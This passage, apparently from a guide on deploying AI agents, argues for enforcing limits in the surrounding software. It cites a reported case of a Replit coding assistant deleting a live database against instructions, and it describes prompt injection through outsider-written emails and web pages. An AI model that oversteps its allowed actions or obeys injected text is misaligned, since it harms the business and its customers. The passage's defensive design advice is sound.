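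The surrounding software should enforce the limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent with read-only access could not have deleted it. The shop can likewise cap each refund and the daily total, and require a person to approve any irreversible action. The daily cap matters because the agent may repeat the same error with hundreds of customers before anyone notices.

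The same limits reduce the harm from malicious text. Besides its user's requests, an agent reads emails, web pages and documents, which an outsider may have written to change what the agent does. Handling typos and paraphrases well doesn't show that an agent can resist such attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The threat model should state who can supply text to the agent and what they could gain. Filters and training may reduce the risk, but the shop should assume that some harmful text will get through, and should therefore give the agent access only to the data and actions its task needs.
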